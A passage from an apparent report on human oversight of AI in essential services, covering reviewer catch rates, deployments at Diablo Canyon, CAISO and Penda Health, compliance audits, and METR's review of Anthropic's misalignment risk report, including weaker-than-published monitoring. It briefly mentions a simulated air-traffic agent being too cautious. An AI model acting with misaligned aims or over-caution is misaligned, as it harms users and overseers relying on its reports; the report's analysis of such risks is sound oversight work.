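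**Explanations** were disappointing. A list of requirements and assumptions helped people identify wrong answers faster (230 seconds on average instead of 271) but did not help them catch more. It also raised their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. People probably saw the green tick beside each requirement as evidence, even when the agent had ticked the wrong thing.

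Explanations may work better if they show what the AI paid attention to instead of arguing for its conclusion. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched agents direct simulated traffic on a display that marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant. They noticed that one agent was treating an aircraft as a concern even though it was catching up with another at only 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing". Their expertise let them see at once that the agent was too cautious. However, the sessions were observational and did not measure how many errors the controllers missed.

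**Training** has a mixed record. Twenty hours of it did not protect the doctors in Pakistan, although the study had no untrained group to show how much worse they would have done without it. In the coding experiment, experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, but programming skill did. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. An operator choosing reviewers should probably value knowledge of the equipment, such as pumps, over experience with chatbots. More specific instruction may also help. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator experiment in which people who were taught about automation bias and told to verify the system did better than a control group.

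In the same experiment, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, which is a reason not to rely on a second person's sign-off. Making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias in another flight simulation.

**Deciding first** means committing to a judgement before seeing the AI's assessment. As *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* explains, this should make people less inclined to go along with the AI's mistakes. The primary care simulation gives a rough upper limit on the benefit. Doctors who saw the AI's wrong diagnosis matched it 57% of the time, but those who never saw it still matched it 40% of the time. Deciding first might remove that 17-point difference, but it can't prevent errors that people would make anyway. It also gives up much of the time saved, since the person does the work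 before looking at the AI's assessment.

**Limiting the number of approvals** has the strongest argument behind it but the least direct evidence. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending a reviewer more actions can make a system less safe, because each request uses up some attention. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent proposes 500 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous. If a tired reviewer sees all 500 and catches 30% of the dangerous ones, 7 get through. If a filter passes on only 50, including 9 of the dangerous ones, and a fresher reviewer catches 80% of those, about 3 get through. The result depends on the filter: if it missed half of the dangerous actions, 6 would get through, only one fewer than with no filter.

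### Green's argument and the replies

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people mostly cannot do the checking that human oversight rules require of them. He argued that the rules also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the person overseeing the system, who then takes the blame when something goes wrong. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

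This criticism also applies to infrastructure regulators. The European Commission's draft guidelines, for instance, leave a grid anomaly detector out of the high-risk category partly because a person checks what it finds. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents, writing that the standard logs create "an illusion of accountability". They still expect human review to remain necessary, because users often change their minds about what counts as a correct result while the agent is working.

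The usual reply is that oversight fails when designers ignore human limits, and that better designs can work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating reviewers between tasks, choosing reviewers with the right expertise, and ensuring they do not benefit from approving the output. It also suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. These proposals are sensible but are not test results.

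The experiments largely support Green's first claim. Reviewers missed about half of the errors or more in both agent studies, and even very experienced radiologists got most of the misleading mammograms wrong. But reviewers did catch 39% of silent defects, so Green's "cannot" is too strong. The remedies only partly support the reply. A blunt warning and case-by-case ratings both helped, but neither made people reliable enough to be the only protection against a dangerous error.

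The second claim is that a promise of human review leads organisations to adopt systems they would otherwise reject. The experiments do not test this, because they measure reviewers and not the managers who decide what to buy. The claim is plausible enough that operators should ask whether they would still accept a system if its reviewer caught only four errors in ten. If they would not, the system needs a stronger safeguard, such as a fixed limit on what it can do.

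Operators can also test how often their own reviewers catch errors by planting some in the AI output. The planted errors need to be as plausible as the model's own, and operators need to remove any that reviewers miss before a crew acts on them. If a planner catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the planner's true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 27% and 54%.

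## Studies of systems in use

Planted errors can show how often a reviewer catches mistakes, but finding out whether an AI tool improves a service in daily use requires comparing the working system with an alternative. Energy companies have published very few such comparisons and health services have published many more, so the best evidence on LLMs in essential services comes from clinics.

### The document assistant at Diablo Canyon

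Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs Diablo Canyon, California's last operating nuclear power plant. In November 2024 it announced the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant, a tool called Neutron Enterprise from the startup Atomic Canyon. Staff use it to search and summarise technical and regulatory documents. According to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used*, the first users could search only the US nuclear regulator's public documents, and PG&E planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports in the third quarter of 2025. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) provided a supercomputer to train the search models. In ORNL's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*, a plant director describes a tool that by then covered Diablo Canyon's own documents.

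The tool runs on computers at the plant without cloud access, so sensitive documents stay on site. Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, calls it a "copilot", not a "decision-maker". The tool does not change the documents it searches, so staff can check a summary against the original.

Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, argues that the tool is safe to rely on for searches because staff can go back to the old databases and paper files if a search fails. This fallback works well if the tool finds nothing. But if it finds four of five relevant reports on a valve, the engineer has no obvious reason to keep looking, and the fifth might describe an earlier failure of that valve.

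Zawalick estimates that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching for documents, roughly seven or eight full-time jobs, but this figure does not measure how much time the tool saves. At launch, PG&E predicted that searches would take seconds instead of hours (World Nuclear News, *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon*). Zawalick told Utility Dive that hard data on time savings would not be available until the tool had been in use for some time. In ORNL's later article, she reports higher productivity "in certain areas" but gives no figures.

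The same article describes an investigation of a single valve that took 181 working days. It gives no comparable figure for an investigation with the tool, and a single figure would prove little because some faults are much harder to trace than others. PG&E could get better evidence at little expense by having engineers answer a set of past questions, half with the tool and half with the old databases, and counting the hours spent and documents missed with each.

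The state-appointed Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee learned about the project from the press. A representative then made two fact-finding visits, in December 2024 and January 2025, and the committee concluded that the plant's use of AI was positive and raised no safety concerns. This was a useful outside opinion, but the visits took place before the tool covered the plant's own documents.

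Critics mostly worry about how the tool will be used next. Tamara Kneese, of the nonprofit Data & Society, accepts that AI can make document searches more efficient but doubts that PG&E will stop there. Dawn Addis, who represents the area in the state assembly, told The Markup that questions about safety, oversight and jobs remain unanswered. Their concern is reasonable, because managers at the plant have told ORNL that they want to use the tool to develop procedures, training and assessments. An error in a newly drafted procedure could be harder to catch than one in a summary, because an engineer may have no original document to check it against.

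### The California grid operator's pilot

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) balances the grid for about 80% of the state, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). It processes hundreds of outages a day, including requests to take lines or generators out of service for maintenance. Staff check each request because a wrong entry can cause problems on the live grid.

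In July 2025 CAISO was testing Genie, a set of AI agents from the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI). One agent picks out keywords and flags discrepancies, another finds similar past outages, and others write nightly reports. Genie can also direct staff to the relevant paragraphs of operating procedures.

In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe the safeguards from CAISO's perspective. Genie's suggestions are advisory, with staff making the final decision, and its answers refer to the underlying records. Any wider use will need testing, review and executive approval. The models run in OATI's data centres, where CAISO's data was already stored, and staff were testing each agent separately before combining them.

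CAISO had no results to report at that stage. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, CAISO had chosen review time as its first measure and was still working out how long reviews took without AI. The plan was to build Genie into the outage software by December 2025, but neither CAISO nor OATI appears to have published results since.

Establishing the baseline first was sensible, but review time alone is a risky measure because reviewers may get faster by no longer checking Genie's suggestions. CAISO would also need to count the faulty requests that staff miss with and without Genie.

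EPRI has built a similar assistant, which answers questions about grid alarms. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) describes a design that keeps operational data separate from the LLM, with guardrails that "eliminate hallucinations". The slides include a demonstration but no error rates. The separation may well stop the LLM from inventing a voltage reading. But the LLM still writes the explanations of the results, and the latest version also suggests basic actions, so EPRI needs to test its claim that the guardrails eliminate hallucinations.

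### Fewer errors at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's LLM tool, AI Consult, reviews the medical record as the clinician fills it in and responds with a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red signal before continuing but can then leave the plan unchanged.

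*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly assigned the tool to half of the clinicians. For the others, it ran invisibly, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have raised. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

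In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Judging from the published figures, raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that such high starting rates, along with an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors, may have inflated the reductions. Pairs of raters also agreed only modestly on which records contained errors.

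AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much this could have biased the results. A larger problem is that the main results measure what clinicians wrote rather than how patients fared. Of the patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better eight days after their visits. The difference was not statistically significant.

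### What changed when Penda supported the tool

In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left nearly as many unresolved as colleagues who could not. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach others, shared examples of useful alerts and showed clinicians how they ranked on unresolved alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

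| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction with active support |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6%; not significant | 16% |
| Treatment | 4%; not significant | 13% |

Korom and colleagues treat the improvement as evidence for active support. The support probably helped, but Penda also made AI Consult much faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month, and clinicians had more practice with it by March. Chance could also explain part of the gap. By a rough calculation, there would be about a 7% chance of a difference at least this large if the tool's effect on treatment errors had been the same in both periods.

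The ranking also rewarded clinicians for getting good ratings from the model, even though they were supposed to catch its mistakes. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so this incentive may have done more good than harm. But the green signals were not very reliable, as the raters found treatment errors in 34% of visits where AI Consult's last response on treatment was green.

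### Better records without better recovery

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed patients more closely in a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and followed them for 14 days. The team came mainly from research institutes in Kenya and Britain but included Penda staff.

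Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show a benefit to patients, and it made a large benefit unlikely because the estimates ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

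Judging from the written records, expert reviewers were more likely to find diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is a fair description of the records but could easily lead readers to think that patients did better.

The gap has at least two possible explanations. Treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients in both groups, so even much better decisions could have raised the success rate only slightly. Reviewers may also reward a well-written plan whether or not it suits the patient.

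Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested the second explanation at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan and then revised it after feedback from an LLM. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, so the LLM's advice never affected the patient's care. The physician later rated both of the health worker's plans without knowing which one the LLM had influenced.

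Health workers overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after receiving it. Academic physicians who saw only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the detection of malaria, urinary tract infections or anaemia.

The tool and staff differed from Penda's, so this finding does not overturn the Kenyan results, but it is a good reason to distrust reviews of paperwork as a measure of care. The same caution applies to a utility that asks engineers to rate AI-written work orders, because a clear and complete order can still send the crew to the wrong valve.

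### How well clinicians filtered the advice

These studies also measured human oversight under fairly realistic conditions. In Kano, health workers followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations, and were only slightly more likely than chance to follow those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Abaluck and colleagues therefore conclude that the health workers did not filter out the less helpful advice.

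At Penda, clinicians had the opposite problem. In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20% fully and ignored 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 28% of cases. Since few alerts were bad, the usual mistake must have been failing to act fully on good advice.

An earlier version of AI Consult gave harmful advice more often. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. In 8.0% of visits, the tool led the clinician to remove a risk completely from the original notes.

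Penda's own audit of the early version found no unsafe advice in 100 cases. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000. Either the tool changed between the two reviews or, more likely, the reviewers applied different standards. An operator that audits its own AI should therefore have outsiders judge some of the same cases.

### The Swedish mammography trial

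Stronger evidence exists for a kind of AI that is not generative. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI support. The software estimated the risk of cancer in each set of X-ray images and highlighted suspicious areas.

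In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the AI group, low-risk mammograms went to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, so a person always read the images. An interim analysis had found that this reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

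The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. They matter because they tend to be more aggressive and because the screening missed some of them.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

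ecancer presents the first row as a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met that test narrowly. The improvement in detection was statistically significant.

This trial is stronger than the Penda studies mainly because the researchers specified in advance a result that matters to patients, followed the women for two years and recruited enough of them to detect a serious worsening. They also compared the AI with good existing practice, and Swedish public bodies and a cancer charity paid for the work. However, the trial covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with radiologists who were moderately to highly experienced.

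Breast screening is unusually easy to study because it involves a single question, and later diagnoses largely show whether the answer was right. Primary care is harder to study. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions at Penda would have required more than 100,000 patients. Serious accidents at nuclear plants are too rare for a trial to use as its outcome, so operators will have to rely on intermediate measures, such as missed documents or wrongly planned repairs, and check that these predict trouble.

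### Separating the safeguards from the tool

None of these studies isolates the effect of a framework. Most either compare using a tool and all its safeguards with using no tool, or have no comparison yet.

| System | Who measured it | Comparison | What it reveals about a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron Enterprise at Diablo Canyon | PG&E, by estimate | None published | Nothing yet |
| Genie at CAISO | CAISO and OATI, planned | Review times without Genie | Nothing yet |
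| AI Consult, first study | Penda and OpenAI | Clinicians without the tool; the first month against later weeks | A hint that active support helps |
| AI Consult, randomised trial | Research institutes with Penda | Clinicians without the tool | How clinicians respond to alerts, but not what happens without their review |
| LLM feedback in Kano | Academic and World Bank researchers with the clinics | The same worker's plan before feedback | Health workers filtered advice poorly |
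| AI-supported mammography | Academic researchers | Two radiologists without AI | Nothing separate from the AI |

For ethical reasons, the Swedish trial had no group in which AI worked without a radiologist, so it cannot show how much the radiologist's reading contributed. Several Kenyan bodies approved the first Penda study, but that approval covered everyone in it, so nobody can tell from the results whether the ethical review prevented harm.

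The change at Penda after the first month comes closest to isolating the effect of an organisational measure. But coaching clinicians to act on alerts is mostly meant to increase use of a tool, whereas security controls and human approval are meant to limit what it can do. The randomised trial provides little evidence about the effect of coaching. It added no incentives to use AI Consult, but it began four days after the first study ended, in the same network, so some of the control group may already have learned from the tool.

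Penda could have isolated the effect of coaching by coaching a randomly chosen half of the clinicians who had AI Consult. A water company with 20 similar sites could require a second sensor reading before AI-recommended repairs at ten of them, then compare the number of unnecessary or failed repairs between the two groups. Randomly removing a safeguard that protects lives would be unethical, but adding one in stages, in a random order, would often be acceptable.

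### The choice of low-risk tasks

The choice of task could explain most of any success at Diablo Canyon and CAISO. Lauderdale described record retrieval to Utility Dive as "a low-risk environment", and Genie only advises people who already know how to review an outage. Neither system controls equipment, so a long period without reported harm would be likely even if the other safeguards did very little.

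The health tools do work that can hurt people, but their outputs reach patients only through a clinician or radiologist. In the randomised trial at Penda, six patients died and 27 were admitted to hospital, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to AI Consult. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms, and reports of failures in service are a better source of evidence on them.

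The agencies also advise starting agents on low-risk work, and EPRI gives utilities the same advice, so a good result at Diablo Canyon would partly support it. That result would not justify giving the same tool a riskier job. If PG&E wants AI to draft maintenance procedures, it should first have engineers compare a sample of drafts with procedures written in the usual way and count missing and dangerous steps, because hours saved on document searches don't measure whether the drafts are complete or safe.

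## Surveys and audits of whether organisations comply

Most figures on how often operators put safeguards in place come from surveys in which organisations report on themselves. Audit findings deserve more trust because auditors read documents and interview staff, but the audits discussed here cover US government bodies and one AI developer, not private utilities.

### Risk assessments for 17 parts of US infrastructure

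President Biden's 2023 executive order gave the nine federal agencies that oversee critical infrastructure 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. They submitted 17 assessments to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), covering 16 sectors and one subsector. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared these assessments with six steps drawn from federal guidance.

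| Step | Completed fully | Fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 in part |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks, including their likelihood | 0 | 16 in part, 1 entirely |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 entirely |
| Match those measures to the risks | 0 | 7 in part, 10 entirely |

Only one assessment considered how likely any of the risks were. Without estimates of likelihood, an agency cannot tell operators which of the remedies it lists to pay for first.

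The agencies blamed the short deadline and the lack of data on AI use. But the DHS template left out the same three steps that none of them completed, so they seem to have mostly followed the template. GAO's standard is also fairly demanding, since the likelihood of an AI failure is hard to quantify. Still, an agency could have ranked risks roughly as rare, occasional or frequent.

DHS agreed to fix its guidance and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. GAO's recommendation was still open in February 2026, and GAO gave a new estimated completion date of 31 March 2027. DHS attributes the delay to a wider review of infrastructure policy. GAO notes elsewhere that President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025, when the second round of assessments was due.

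GAO did not say which sector produced which assessment, so a water company cannot tell whether its sector's assessment was one of the better ones. The audit covered only the agencies' paperwork, not what any operator did.

### Chatbots in veterans' hospitals

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals itself, so an audit of its AI tools comes closer to testing an operator's compliance. The VA must also follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which requires federal agencies to identify "high-impact" uses of AI and apply minimum practices to them, such as testing before deployment and human oversight.

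The department's inspector general examined two general-purpose chatbots that staff may use with patient information. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) reports that staff used them mostly to draft clinical notes and summarise care. Of 135 prompts in an internal sharing application, 79 were clinical. Even so, the department had not classed either chatbot as high-impact, so the minimum practices did not apply. Its leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for checking the output.

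The department had classed another tool that drafts clinical notes as high-impact. A doctor could therefore produce similar notes with either tool, but only one came with mandatory safeguards. An agency can report that every system on its high-impact list complies while staff do the same work with an unlisted one. The EU's "safety component" test could create the same problem for control-room chatbots.

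VA OIG made three recommendations, including that the department evaluate the chatbots as high-impact and add monitoring of AI risks to its patient safety programmes. The department accepted two and agreed with the third in principle. It has also begun to enable staff to report AI-related events through its patient safety system.

Agencies can also waive a required practice. According to FedScoop, the Department of Energy waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and was one of the few agencies using a waiver. The waiver seems sensible, since the tool retrieves lessons learned from past documents. More fundamentally, agencies may not know what a good check involves. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* reports that OMB's guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges and did not clearly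 explain how to evaluate and audit AI systems.

### Hospitals that test their own models

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their technology every year, with federal funding. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those hospitals, 82% had evaluated models for accuracy and 74% for bias.

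Hospitals reported what share of their models they had evaluated using their own data or their parent system's. The 82% includes hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. Counting only those that had tested most or all of them lowers the figures to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias.

Published figures for the share of hospitals that evaluated their models in 2023 differ, probably because the hospitals were counted differently. Chang and colleagues report 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias, whereas a Health Affairs study described by Healthcare Dive gives 61% and 44%. The lower figures are close to the 63% and 44% that Chang and colleagues found for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models.

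Even the stricter figures may be too high. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. The answers were weighted to correct for differences in hospital size, ownership and location, but weighting cannot correct for hospitals that did not respond because they had done no testing. Although the survey went to whoever knew most about each hospital's health IT, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" about accuracy and 21% about bias. Nobody checked the answers, and a "yes" does not show what the test found or whether the hospital acted on it.

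Hospitals in a larger system were more likely than independent ones to have tested all or most of their models for accuracy (76% against 41%) and bias (62% against 31%). This may be partly because a central team can test a model once and every hospital in the system can then report that test.

These figures are weak evidence about generative AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, mostly to write notes from recorded consultations. The survey had a 55% response rate, and they analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals. They compare the 77% with 32% a year earlier, but the earlier figure covered only tools integrated with electronic health records. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, which is still a very fast rise. The survey measured adoption and not testing, so it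 doesn't show whether hospitals test their note-writing tools as often as their predictive models.

### AI in industrial control environments

Surveys of industry differ even on how many companies use AI. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI* (2026) reports that 61% of the more than 1,000 decision-makers surveyed by Cisco said they were deploying industrial AI at scale. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) reports that only 19% of the more than 1,600 security and operations leaders surveyed by Palo Alto Networks used AI in four or more operational areas. The questions differ, and "at scale" is vague. Both companies sell security products and benefit from surveys that show rapid adoption and worried managers.

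Three other surveys asked about safeguards. The SANS Institute, a security training company, ran two of them. One, a sponsored survey on AI in OT, found that 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). The other, reported in Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), covered industrial security in general and had 696 respondents. Takepoint Research ran the third survey for two security vendors, one of which, Nozomi Networks, published the results in *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026).

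| What the guidance asks for | What respondents reported | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI's active control of equipment | 26% of AI systems in operation can write data or commands to control systems; for another 26%, respondents were unsure | SANS, AI in OT |
| An understanding of how AI could affect the plant | 11.9% have formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity | Takepoint |
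| Tested protection for AI systems | Just over a third have controls against manipulation; 7.6% are very confident because they have tested them | Takepoint |
| A working manual fallback | 15% could run critical processes safely by hand for more than 48 hours; 40% did not know | SANS, industrial security |

The first row is the most worrying. The December 2025 guidance allows AI to write to a control system if a person approves each change or fixed limits block dangerous values. But an operator that does not know whether its AI can send commands cannot have set such limits deliberately. Most of the systems that can write do so through a cloud connection, whereas CISA and its partners prefer a one-way flow of data.

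The vendors behind the Takepoint survey have an interest in finding weak protection, because they sell the remedy. Neither Nozomi's announcement nor Help Net Security's account of the AI survey gives a sample size, so the decimal places in the Takepoint figures suggest more precision than is justified. The broad pattern is probably right, since even respondents who wanted to look good admitted gaps.

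Survey results also depend on who answers. Every security leader in the SANS industrial survey expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the whole IT network, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual control. The practitioners who might have to provide that control were much less sure, as the last row of the table shows. SANS asked the two groups different questions, and the leaders' sample was smaller, so the contrast is only suggestive. But only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical testing, so most had little evidence for their confidence. An operator would do well to consult the staff who might have to run the plant manually before answering a compliance questionnaire.

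### Shadow AI

Staff use of unapproved tools is the hardest part of compliance to measure, because an organisation can't report what it doesn't know about. GAO (2026), itself an auditor, lists unauthorised use among the risks in its own AI strategy. An organisation may also know little about how staff use approved tools. At the veterans' hospitals, VA OIG found no way to measure how widely staff used the two approved chatbots for clinical care.

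A utility's answer to "Do your staff use unapproved AI?" is therefore close to worthless. An anonymous staff survey would be better, and so would a count of visits from company computers to well-known chatbot sites, though neither would catch everything. The count would miss a maintenance engineer who photographs a fault code with a personal phone and sends it to a chatbot, because that leaves no trace on the company's network.

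### METR's check on a developer

Operators that use LLMs depend on developers' safety claims. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a 186-page risk report in August 2026. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the report covers three threats: misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

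METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

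METR's agreement is much less reassuring for operators because it rests on the model's limited capability. Good safeguards might still work on a stronger model, but capability will not stay limited as models improve. A utility that accepted a model in July for this reason would need to reconsider when the supplier replaced it. METR also did not assess whether the model would give correct advice about a pump, and low catastrophic risk does not show that it would.

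Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An operator that read only the public report would have missed this. Outside review can also change what a developer publishes. After an earlier review of the section on automated research, METR (2026) issued an updated version and expected Anthropic to revise its public report similarly.

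However, such reviews depend on the developer's cooperation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a later METR study for which Anthropic invited the researchers in and gave them internal data. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company's extensive redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. Even so, a typical vendor of maintenance software allows far less outside scrutiny.

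### Why compliance varies

Operators can ignore most of the frameworks without penalty. A new certification for AI in healthcare organisations, which covers governance, data, bias, monitoring and training, is also optional for now (HIT Consultant, 2026). But the veterans' hospitals had binding rules and still did not apply them to two widely used tools, so the lack of legal force only partly explains non-compliance.

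The **cost** and staff time that AI governance requires weigh most on small organisations. Advisory Board (2025) describes a commercial survey of 182 hospital leaders in which small hospitals planned to spend a median of 2.3% of their IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance, against 6.8% at large health systems. Small hospitals are thus spending a smaller share of what is presumably a smaller budget. Comparable figures for small utilities would be useful, but the staff time can be illustrated with an example. If vetting an assistant takes 300 hours, that is less than 1% of a 20-person IT department's yearly working hours, but about a sixth of the yearly hours at the water utility with a single IT employee.

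Expertise is scarce even where money is less of a problem. When GAO asked five US agencies, including the Department of Defense, about buying AI, their difficulties included access to experts, contract terms, testing and price. A small water company is unlikely to find this easier. Some plants also depend on very few people for their existing equipment. In the SANS industrial survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk. Those veterans are also best able to judge an AI system's advice, but assessing the system takes them away from work the plant already needs.

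**Opaque suppliers** can prevent even an operator with money and experts from checking its AI systems. Four in five of the hospital leaders said that vendors' claims about AI were difficult to verify without formal governance. In industry, a single system may combine one company's AI platform, another's cloud and a third's controllers. According to Help Net Security, SANS found that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands to the plant. This probably explains many of the "unsure" answers in the table. An operator therefore has to test the connection itself or use the contract to require an answer from its suppliers.

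### The operators' case against overlapping frameworks

Operators can fairly object that several frameworks make the same recommendations in different words. A US utility following all the advice addressed to it would need to compare its AI inventory, risk assessment and incident plan with documents from DHS, NIST, CISA and the agencies that issued the guidance on agents. Each comparison takes time from the same few people and does not make the utility's systems safer if it has already done the underlying work.

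GAO found that officials at 10 of 12 agencies thought existing federal policy, such as data privacy policy, could present obstacles to adopting generative AI. This does not establish that the policies are useless, since some rules, such as those protecting patients' records, are meant to restrict some uses.

The 17 sector assessments support the objection better. Nine agencies completed the form on time, but the results didn't show which risks were greatest. More forms of that kind would have added work and very little safety. The veterans' hospitals are evidence against the objection. Leaving the chatbots off the high-impact list saved the department some paperwork, but it also removed the requirement to test them before clinicians used them.

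The objection is therefore a better argument against duplicate documents than against tests. Regulators could meet most of it by accepting the same inventory and risk assessment under every framework, while still expecting each operator to show that its fallback works. A shared form would not resolve conflicts between the frameworks, such as the one over using agents for incident response, which the agencies would have to settle.

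### Compliance rates and harm

According to the SANS Institute's 2025 survey, regulated industrial sites had similar rates of security incidents to other sites but almost 50% fewer financial and safety impacts. Regulation may have caused the difference, perhaps by making sites better at containing attacks. But regulated sites may also be larger and richer, with more staff on duty when something breaks, and they may define an "impact" differently. The rules concerned cybersecurity in general, not AI.

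Even this rough comparison was impossible for the chatbots in veterans' hospitals, because when VA OIG examined them, the department had no label that would let an investigator find AI-written notes afterwards. If a wrong note had led to a wrong prescription, investigators could not have distinguished the error from any other, whether or not the clinician had followed every rule. A utility could avoid this problem by recording on each work order whether AI drafted it, which version of the AI was used and who checked the draft, and comparing those entries with the repairs that failed.

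## Incident reports

Few organisations keep records that link AI outputs to later failures, so the public learns of failures in service mostly from victims, journalists and companies that choose to disclose them. These accounts can show how a particular safeguard failed, but not how often such failures happen. More of them involve software companies than power or water companies, although the controls are largely the same.

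### A deleted database and a lost place at the gym

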